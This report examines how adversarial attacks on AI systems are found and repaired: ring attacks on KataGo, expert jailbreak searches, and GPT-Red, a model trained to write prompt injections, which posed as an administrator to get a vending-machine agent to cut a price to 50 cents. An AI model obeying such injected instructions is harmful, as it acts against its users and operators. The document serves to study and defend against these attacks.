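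A group is permanently safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent may play in an eye only if the move captures something. If the group has only one eye, the opponent can fill the empty points around the outside of the group and then capture it by playing in the eye. If it has two, a stone in either eye captures nothing, because the other eye is still empty. A group that can't make two eyes is dead, unless it can connect to a living group or capture some of the stones around it.

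A *cyclic group* forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. To capture it, the attacker keeps a small group alive inside the ring and surrounds the ring from outside. Suppose the ring has no eyes and eight empty crossings beside it. The attacker needs eight moves to fill them, and the defender's seven turns in between are often enough to capture the stones inside or break out. A person can trace the ring and count the crossings, but KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it can no longer save it.

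### A program trained only to beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program created by David Wu, who also wrote the program that won the Arimaa prize. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores what might follow. Each search step, called a visit, extends one line of play and uses the network to judge the result. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo plays like one of Europe's top 100 players without any search and is superhuman with 128 or more visits per move.

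The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that a good player wouldn't make. The adversary began with a random network and would have lost nearly every game against the full program, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo, then moved to later versions and more search as it improved.

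A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while the scoring rules still favoured the adversary. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

Researchers trained another adversary against the patched version of KataGo, and it learned to capture rings of stones. It also beat KataGo without the patch, winning 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move and 72% when it used 10 million. Training the adversary took the equivalent of roughly 2,000 days on one data-centre graphics card, less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

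Amateurs beat the adversary at ordinary Go, although it beat a program that beats professionals. The attack also worked to some extent against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method and used it by hand. Wang and colleagues report that human experts could consistently beat superhuman programs this way, under normal playing conditions and without a computer's help.

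Pelrine's wins are limited evidence of human ingenuity because a machine found the weakness first. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, and the machine needed a copy of KataGo and a great many practice games to find this one. Once people knew about the ring, though, online players soon varied it themselves and found other arrangements of stones that KataGo misjudged in the same way.

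### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions he had written by hand, based on the adversary's strategy. As players reported more examples, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary.

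But the researchers could retrain the adversary too. A version tuned against KataGo's May 2023 network won 47% of games at 4,096 steps. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much training on such positions. Retuning the adversary against that newer network raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. The retuned adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 steps, with only a slight change in strategy.

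Tseng and colleagues also restarted training from an early, weak version of the adversary to encourage it to find a different attack. It found what they call the *gift attack*. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return. The adversary arranges the stones so that this capture would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which Go forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The mistake is odd because the network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 steps but did much worse against deeper search.

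In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tuned another adversary against the May 2024 network, and this adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 steps per move. It built a larger, longer ring than the original. A human expert could also reproduce the attacks on the retrained networks.

| Network under attack | Attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
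|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Retuned ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retuned ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
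| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The original ring trick had largely stopped working by May 2023, about five months after the repair began. But other ring attacks still worked against a network released 17 months after the repair began.

The last three rows of the table come from a much more intensive defence. Tseng and colleagues trained the 2022 network against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against an adversary, compared with the 0.08% KataGo's developer had started with. In each round, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 steps against the adversary it was training on.

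The ninth adversary still beat the final network, although its training had used only 26% as much computing power. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, a setting at which KataGo plays well above superhuman level. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds did protect KataGo against this attacker with the deeper search.

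All the adversaries in this experiment attacked rings. They varied the ring's size and position, and especially the shape of the stones inside it. Human players find these differences minor and can defend against each version about equally easily. KataGo's network apparently learned individual versions of the attack without learning the general rule about rings.

### Is the type of network to blame?

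KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning it combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so such a network might have trouble recognising that the ends meet. A *transformer*, the type of network behind chatbots, can compare distant points directly.

Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program of professional strength that used a transformer designed for images. A newly trained adversary beat that program with a ring attack too.

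*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result from mixing the two types of network. They trained a small convolutional network and a small mixed network on a million games between people, then measured how likely each was to fall for the ring attack in 24 games from Wang and colleagues' work. The figure was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one.

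The mixed design evidently helps a program recognise rings. But the 24 games came from an attack on a different program, and KataGo's history shows that success against an old attack is weak evidence that a program will withstand a new one.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo gained transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis website AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's official networks only up to May 2024, and their own transformer was a separate program, so it remains unknown whether a newly trained adversary could beat the new networks.

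Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *Go lives* that the ring trick no longer works against KataGo. He expects that many other weaknesses exist, but that each wouldn't last long because the developers could train KataGo on it. That fits the original attack but not the later ones, which kept working after the developers had trained KataGo on rings for well over a year.

### Shin Jin-seo's head start

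Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He took Black and began each game with two stones on the board. KataGo received half a point in compensation instead of the usual 6.5 or 7.5. Morse values this head start at about 18 points, where a point is roughly one intersection of territory.

Shin also had far more time. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, which is a weak source because it is machine-written. The RTX 3090 is a consumer card from 2020.

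On 17 July, Shin resigned after 245 moves, as 이 reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026). According to Morse, a strange early move by KataGo made Shin suspect the program was playing to unsettle him. He was too cautious at first and then too aggressive, and lost a fight he had started in the centre.

Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) called him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. He had chosen a long, well-known opening sequence that filled much of one corner and left less room for KataGo to catch up. He struggled later in the game and told reporters that at one point he thought he would lose.

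Shin won the last game on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves, as 천 reported in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026). 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his strategy of avoiding fights and taking territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives a similar account but also describes an attack from move 80 that he turned into a large territory along the top.

The strategy makes sense for a player who starts ahead. If KataGo's own estimate of 18.5 points at the start of the last game is right, Shin lost:

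18.5 − 11.5 = 7 points in about 110 moves, or 0.06 points per move

In the second game he lost 14 points in about 145 moves, or 0.10 per move. He could lose up to 0.17 points per move over 110 moves and still win. A fight puts the lead at risk because one mistake can lose a whole group, which may be worth more than the lead. Morse thinks Shin gave up some points on purpose in the last game to keep the position simple.

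Shin's strategy didn't exploit a specific weakness in KataGo. A much weaker player who copied it would lose points too quickly, whereas the ring attack works even for an adversary that loses to amateurs. Morse said the ring was "not at all part of" Shin's wins. The opening in the second game comes closest to a countermeasure. KataGo has no information about whether its opponent has memorised a sequence, so Morse thinks its evaluation allowed for complications that Shin already knew how to handle. Even there, Shin was mainly protecting a lead that the rules had given him.

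Shin was the first person to defeat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described him as the first person to defeat it, but experts had already done so in unofficial games, using the ring and without a handicap.

Shin's result was still surprising. Morse estimates that FineArt, another leading program, wins about 90% of its games against professionals who start with two stones and have one minute per move. If Shin had had only a 10% chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been:

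3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

His real chances were therefore probably much better than 10%. He is stronger than most professionals, but his extra time must have helped, as it does in handicap chess. Similarly, Lee Sedol, who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, lost private games to an AI program with a two-stone handicap, but narrowly won when the program had 20 seconds per move and he had unlimited time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

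KataGo's settings probably helped Shin too. The program has a handicap mode, which it learned in games where one copy searched much further than the other. In this mode, it plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will struggle to answer. Morse says the organisers turned these features down for the match. The sponsors have talked of turning them up next year and letting KataGo search during its opponent's turns.

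### Does robustness lag behind skill?

The ring attack could mean that a program's *robustness*, its ability to withstand opponents who look for its weaknesses, lags far behind its skill in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to achieve robustness, because the attacker can only make legal moves, the program already trains against an opponent trying to beat it, and better defence needn't weaken its ordinary play. Yet KataGo, which is far stronger than any person, kept losing to a method that novices can learn to stop.

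KataGo also isn't the only program with such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues mention that another research group attacked a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which uses a training method similar to KataGo's. That group's attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 steps of search. A programming error in KataGo is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The alternative explanation is that the repair was too small. KataGo's developer devoted less than 1% of the training games to the problem, and he had a reason to limit them, since most people use KataGo to analyse normal play. This may well explain why the official networks stayed vulnerable. It is a less convincing explanation for the nine-round experiment. Nearly a fifth of the games there were against an adversary, and the final network still lost 42% of games to the last adversary at 65,536 steps.

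The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the whole cause of the weakness, but Tseng and colleagues attacked only programs that had learned mainly by self-play. They suspect that playing against an identical opponent discourages exploration, so the program never discovers that its way of judging groups fails for rings. If so, the weakness may come more from self-play than from machine learning in general. They think a robust Go program may be possible but would probably need significant design changes.

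The evidence is strong that superhuman skill doesn't produce robustness by itself, and that training on many examples of one attack doesn't reliably teach a program to stop variants of it. The evidence on how hard a lasting repair would be is much weaker, because nobody in these experiments trained a program against many different kinds of opponent from the beginning. The attackers also had an unusual advantage, because they could practise without limit against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats.

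## What decides how fast a gap closes?

KataGo's developer largely stopped the original ring attack within about five months, but a larger ring still beat the program a year after that. The lifetime of one trick therefore doesn't show how often people have a trick that works, which also depends on how long they take to find the next one and how many other tricks each repair stops.

### A simple model

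If a trick works for L days on average, and people then need D days to find the next one, they have a working trick for this share of the time:

L ÷ (L + D)

In Facebook's attack cycle, L is the time the attacker controls and D is the time the defender controls. Suppose a trick works for 30 days and the next one takes 10 days to find. People then have a working trick 75% of the time. If the operator learns to close gaps in two days, the share falls to 17%. But if people then learn to find a new trick in one day, it rises to 67%, only slightly below the original 75%, even though the operator now closes gaps 15 times faster.

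L has to be the mean lifetime, which a few long-lasting tricks can raise sharply. If nine tricks last one day each and a tenth lasts 291 days, the mean is 30 days. If D is 10 days, people have a working trick 75% of the time, even though most tricks last only a day.

D can be very short. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts looked for *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for a leading system, using a weakness that was already public. For another system, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method. If each jailbreak then worked for two days, an expert who searched without a break would have a working one 99.7% of the time against the older system and about 87% of the time against the newer one.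 Making D 40 times longer has little effect while it is still much shorter than L.

The formula also assumes that people never run out of tricks. Suppose instead that they have ten, each of which works for 30 days once they start using it. If each repair stops only the trick it was made for, the ten tricks last 300 days in total. If each repair also stops half of the tricks left, the first repair leaves four or five, the second leaves about two, and the third usually leaves none. People can then use only about three tricks, which last about 90 days in total. To get the same result through speed alone, the operator would have to close each gap in nine days instead of 30. How far a repair generalises can therefore matter as much as how quickly it comes.

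*Rapid Response* (2024) compared two kinds of repair against jailbreaks. One blocked messages that matched certain text patterns, and the other retrained a separate guard model that checks messages. After a single example of each attack strategy, both cut the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold. Against altered versions of the attacks, however, the text patterns lost more of their effect than the retrained guard did. The two repairs were about equally quick, but the guard would have left attackers with fewer working attacks.

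The model leaves out several things. People can look for the next trick while the current one still works, and if they always find it in time, they never have to wait. L and D also affect each other. For example, a ban wave is meant to lengthen D but also lengthens L. Old tricks can start working again, as some did when SpamAssassin's developers removed rules. The model also ignores how many people know a trick and what it achieves, which can range from getting a single message through to emptying a bank account.

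### Why some gaps close sooner than others

Nobody can start fixing a failure before noticing it. When a professional beat OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 program by buying a magic wand early, the engineers could see that the program had lost and what he had bought. By contrast, a payment company won't hear about a fraudulent charge from a customer who doesn't read the card statement.

People discover some failures too late for a fix to help much. Facebook detected a phishing attack in its eighth hour, while the attacker was still using the same messages. But victims of investment scams sometimes take years to realise what happened, and by then the fraudsters may be using a different story.

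The time needed for retraining also varies widely. The company behind Lineage W can retrain its bot detector within nine hours of a game update because it collects new data and repeats an existing procedure. The repairs to GT Sophy took up to 111 days because its developers had to diagnose three faults and then redesign parts of the program and its training.

Computing may be the smaller part of the burden of updating a large language model. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main burden of updating a model in use is that it loses its certification. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval, all for one exact version. A company that changes the model has to repeat some of this work or rely on results for a version it no longer runs. If anyone can download a model, its developer can't repair the old copies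 that people keep, as the UK AI Security Institute's report points out.

How much people lose by changing a trick mostly affects D. Spammers lose nothing by respelling a word, so a filter that recognises one spelling gains very little time. A game bot's owner can make it behave less repetitively, but then it earns less. At some point the disguise costs more than the bot brings in, even if the owner knows exactly how the detector works.

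Practising in private also helps attackers. KataGo's attackers could practise on their own copy of the program, whereas AlphaStar's opponents on the public servers didn't know when they were facing it.

Finally, someone has to want to close the gap. Riot has to keep cheaters out of Valorant or lose honest players. OpenAI had much less reason to keep fixing its one-on-one Dota 2 program after it switched to the team game.

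The same seems to be true of language models. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but some took far more work to find than others. It attributes the difference mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Across models, scores on a test of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Go programs likewise became superhuman while still misjudging rings of stones.

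### Three kinds of adaptation

A system can change in three ways after a trick succeeds, and they differ in how often a person can use the trick.

| Kind of adaptation | Cases described so far | How long the trick remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the system | KataGo, GT Sophy, the Dota 2 program, SpamAssassin's rules, Stripe's fraud models | Until the next version comes out |
| The system updates itself between encounters | Libratus's nightly repairs, Bayesian spam filters that learn from users' reports, NCSOFT's bot detector | Until the next update, often hours or days later |
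| The system adjusts within one encounter | Libratus's response to an unusual bet during a hand, CAPTCHA agents that try a move and check the result | Possibly only once |

Most of the cases belong in the top row, and the bottom row has the weakest examples. Libratus calculated a response to the exact bet it faced, which isn't the same as learning from a loss. AlphaStar didn't learn during a game, so MaNa could keep repeating the same raid.

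Chatbots combine the kinds. They can adjust within a conversation because they read everything said so far before they answer, but their *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how they respond, usually stay fixed after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives an imagined example in which people use such a model for months before developers train, evaluate and release the next one. Some chatbots also keep notes about a user between conversations, which doesn't change the weights either.

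Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 (*When AI Models Can Continually Learn*) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Narrower products had come closer. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a programming assistant that learns from its users' reactions, with a new version every five hours. At that pace, a trick could stop working the day someone first used it, if users' reactions showed that something had gone wrong.

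A system that learns from the people it faces closes some gaps faster, but those people can also try to teach it the wrong thing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that people with bad intentions could easily teach a chatbot to be racist, and even well-meaning users might make it forget its original training. Companies therefore have a good reason not to let a chatbot learn from everyone. Padded spam could mislead a Bayesian filter in much the same way.

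### Models that learn during use

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) defines learning after deployment as writing information from use back into the system so that it affects later behaviour. Researchers do this in two main ways. With *in-context learning*, the system keeps a record of earlier attempts and reads it before the next task. The other way is to update the model's weights, which takes more computing but doesn't use up the limited amount of text the model can read at once.

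Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much leading models gain from experience. They gave each system a series of related tasks in six fields, including database queries, sales forecasts and poker. Then they ran the same tasks again with a fresh start each time and compared the scores:

gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) ÷ (highest possible score − score from a fresh start)

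A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best system in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a full record of its earlier tasks, had an average gain of 25.4%. It gained almost nothing in poker, although a player could have worked out its opponents' strategies from earlier hands.

Special memory software mostly did worse than keeping the full record. It often stored false generalisations or beliefs that were no longer true. In the database tasks, table names and formats changed halfway through, and systems commonly held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. A trick that relies on such a mistaken belief might keep working for some time. But the models tested came out between December 2025 and April 2026, so newer ones may learn better, and the test didn't include systems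 that update their weights.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested weight updates against an opponent that kept adapting. The defender, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. Before any weight updates, the attacker reduced the share of cases in which the defender followed the rules from 54.3% to 27.2%. The defender then attempted 100 scenarios once each while a second graphics card updated its weights.

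The most successful update method was *self-distillation*. A copy of the model receives feedback on an attempt and estimates what the answer should have been, and training moves the original model towards that estimate. The table compares self-distillation with in-context learning and with no learning.

| Method | Rules kept at the end, all scenarios | Rules kept in scenarios not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
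| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| In-context learning | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Weight updates by self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% |

The 61.2% is the better guide to how the model would handle a new attempt, because the 75.2% includes scenarios it had trained on. Even so, 100 encounters were enough to make a large difference, while in-context learning was no better than not learning at all. But the defender had a big advantage, because a program checked every answer against the rules and reported the result at once. A fraud model that had to wait two months for each label would learn much more slowly.

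In November, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a slightly larger model 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a group of office-style apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. In-context learning raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it only a little further, to 51.6%.

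The difference probably comes from the tasks. A code repository stays much the same from one task to the next, so notes about it remain useful, whereas Fallah and colleagues' attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. Mirtaheri and colleagues noticed that the model with notes often skipped checks on the task at hand, presumably because it relied on its notes. Skipping checks saves time in a familiar code repository, but an opponent could exploit it by behaving normally for a while and then changing one detail. Weight updates restored some of the checking, but they came from 16 parallel attempts at each task, and a system in a real contest usually can't repeat the same encounter 16 times.

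### AI systems that search for weaknesses in other AI systems

Developers can close a gap before anyone exploits it if they find it first. *Red-teaming* means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and people used to do most of it by hand. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that found 3.9 times as many weaknesses in one language model as human experts did with the same number of questions.

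OpenAI has gone much further and trained a model, GPT-Red, to find *prompt injections* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). These are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. GPT-Red is allowed to change one web page, email or file that the target agent will read. It tries an attack, sees how the target responds and revises the attack before submitting a final version. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the target gets one for resisting and finishing its original task.

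When attacker and defender trained together, the attacker found a method, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Facebook's engineers described the same cycle, but in training no users get hurt and nobody has to wait for complaints. Few organisations could afford to copy this approach, because training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the corresponding stage of training for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

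GPT-Red also shows how useful private practice is. In scenarios from a public competition, the ordinary model GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers when it had to write attacks without testing them. It did much better when it could test them on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers then had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

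OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To see how far this repair generalised, the researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left whole types of task, including programming, out of the training and tested the model on those. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. That is at least as good as the repairs in the stock-of-tricks example that stop half of the remaining tricks. However, the model might have resisted some of these attacks without the extra training.

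GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 directly and could revise its attempts. This looks like a much better result for the defender than the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, and the variety of attacks may be one reason. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders. In the nine rounds of Go, all the adversaries attacked rings.

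But the test was easier than the one KataGo failed, because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, not against GPT-5.6 itself. KataGo's retrained network also withstood its adversary until researchers retrained the adversary against it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not. GPT-Red had less training with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks.

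Even when weaknesses are found automatically, people still have to work out a repair and release it. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes automating those steps too, using one language model to detect failures and another to write and deploy new safety rules. Closing a gap could then take only as long as detecting the failure. But if nobody reviews the new rules, an attacker could try to trigger false alarms so that the system starts blocking ordinary requests.

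## Are the gaps closing faster than they used to?

Some repairs that once needed an engineer are now partly automated, so gaps should close sooner than they did twenty years ago. *Capability gaps*, which are tasks that people can do and machines can't yet, seem to be closing faster, at least on puzzles that researchers set and score. Exploits are different because they work even against systems that are already very good at their task. By 2011, some single exploits were already failing within about a day, but whole families of exploits have stayed open for years, and the dated cases don't show that these families are being closed any faster.

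### The dated cases

The table lists the cases from the earlier contests that have usable dates. Families come before tricks because a family nearly always outlasts a trick. Within each level, the oldest cases come first.

| Contest | Level | First success | Closed | Closing time | Who closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arimaa | Contest | 2002 | 2015 | 13 years | One independent programmer |
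| Patient play against chess programs | Family | 1990s | About 2003 | About a decade | Programmers, helped by faster computers |
| Distorted-text CAPTCHAs | Family | 1997 | 2014 | 17 years | Google's researchers |
| Spam of the type dominant from 2004 | Family | About 2004 | January 2007 | 2–3 years | SpamAssassin's developers |
| Image spam | Family | By June 2005 | Summer 2007 | About 2 years | Filter makers; spammers also switched to PDFs |
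| Spam of the type growing from 2007 | Family | 2007 | 2009 | About 2 years | SpamAssassin's developers |
| Image-grid CAPTCHAs | Family | 2014 | 2024 | 10 years | University researchers |
| Printed patterns against person detectors | Family | 2019 | Still open in August 2026 | Over 7 years so far | Nobody |
| Face masks | Family | March 2020 | By December 2023 | At most 3 years 9 months | Developers of face recognition |
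| Ring attacks on KataGo | Family | 2022 | Still open in May 2024; unknown since | At least 17 months from the first repair | Nobody, as far as tests show |
| Simulated process checks in CAPTCHAs | Family | June 2026 | Mostly, by October 2026 | About 4 months | Developers of general-purpose models and agent software |
| Animated image spam | Trick | August 2006 | November 2006 | At most 3 months | Developers of a SpamAssassin add-on |
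| One phishing attack on Facebook | Trick | By 2011 | Probably within a day | Over 8 hours | Facebook's software |
| An unusual bet size against Libratus | Trick | January 2017 | The next day, at best | About a day | The program itself, overnight |
| An early magic wand in Dota 2 | Trick | 7 August 2017 | About 10 August 2017 | 3 days | OpenAI's engineers and further self-play |
| Three faults in GT Sophy | Trick | 2 July 2021 | By 21 October 2021 | At most 111 days | Sony's developers |
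| The original ring attack on KataGo | Trick | 2022 | By May 2023 | About 5 months from the first repair | KataGo's developer |

The gaps show little sign of closing faster over time. Spam filters caught up with whole families of tricks in two or three years during the 2000s, whereas image-grid CAPTCHAs, which came later, lasted ten. The quickest fixes for single tricks date from 2011 and 2017, and the two most recent fixes took months. Only the lifespan of CAPTCHAs has fallen steadily, from 17 years to ten years to a few months, and the last figure comes from a simulation.

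Recent closing times also look short because recent gaps that are slow to close haven't had time to do so. A gap that opened in 2024 and has already closed can't have lasted more than three years. A fairer comparison is how many gaps closed within a fixed time, counting only those that opened at least that long ago. Of the six families and contests that opened before 2010, three closed within four years. Of the four that opened between 2010 and 2022, one closed within four years, two didn't, and the fourth is unknown because nobody has tested KataGo's newest networks against rings. These counts don't suggest that gaps are closing faster, but there are so few cases that one more could reverse the result.

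"Closed" also means something different in almost every row. The CAPTCHA dates mark a near-complete break in a laboratory. If the first serious break counted instead, distorted text would have lasted six years and image grids about two. The chess date is based on a handful of matches, and nobody fully tested the Dota 2 repair. The best face-recognition software still fails several times as often on masked faces as on bare ones, but both rates are now very low.

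The cases are also not a fair sample. They were recorded because a famous player, a large company or an embarrassed army was involved. The table has no rows for fraud or online-game cheating, because the companies that fight them seldom publish when a trick first worked. Those companies lose money every day a gap stays open, so their closing times might well differ from those above.

### Three versions of the same test

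The ARC-AGI tests allow a better comparison, because the same organisation has kept looking for tasks that ordinary people can solve and machines can't. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which made the other two.

In version 1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Version 2 has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. Version 3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover what each control does and what counts as winning.

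| Version | Launch | An earlier score | Near-saturation | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 5% in 2024 (GPT-4o) | 87.5% in December 2024 (o3) | About 5 years |
| 2 | 24 March 2025 | 37.6% in December 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 89.2% by 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | At most 14½ months |
| 3 | 25 March 2026 | 7.8% on 9 July 2026 (GPT-5.6) | 99.9% on 2 September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 161 days |

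The figures for version 1 come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI's o3 needed an enormous amount of computing to score 87.5%, at about $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 for a person. It scored 75.7% at a cheaper setting. For version 2, the December score comes from ARC Prize (2025) and the later scores from its running list of results. The news site The Decoder already called version 2 effectively saturated when version 3 came out, which would put version 2's lifetime at about a year.

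The gaps shrank sharply, from five years to about one year and then to five months, but the drop from five years to one may largely reflect a single advance. Language models made almost no progress on version 1 for four years, until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without that ability still did badly on version 1 in March 2026. Versions 2 and 3 both came out after this breakthrough.

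The drop from one year to five months depends on the starting date. A preview of version 3 was already running in summer 2025, according to ARC Prize's list of posts. Counted from then, version 3 lasted just over a year, about as long as version 2. But the official scores come from private games that differ from the public ones, so seeing the format early probably gave developers only limited help.

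### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup with memory features that OpenAI built for the model. The standard setup gives every company's model the same bare interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's memory features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the older parts of a long game.

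Memory seems to account for most of the difference. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% in the standard setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the changed settings aren't specific to the test. People remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so the 99.9% score is arguably the fairer comparison with a human player. But the launch scores came from a bare setup, so the like-for-like improvement is from 0.5% to 62.7%, which leaves part of the gap open.

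Each level's score depends on how many moves the model needs:

level score = (a person's moves ÷ the model's moves)²

A model that finishes a level in twice as many moves as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the person. The test's makers chose this measure because they expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. They thought even an AI that could finish the games would have to try far more moves than a person would to work out the rules.

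With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, so people who gave up don't lower it. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has understood a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Libratus had adjusted within one encounter in a narrow way, by responding to an unusual bet, and Astra did so in dozens of unfamiliar games.

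Other companies followed within weeks. By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had scored over 97% and GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. Smaller models were far behind in October, when Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%, so a puzzle that no longer stops the best models can still stop a cheap one. Astra's 99.9% run was also expensive, at about $340 per game, whereas the human testers earned roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

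### Faster software work and slower repairs

AI models are also getting better at long pieces of software work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means that the horizon grows tenfold in a year:

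2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

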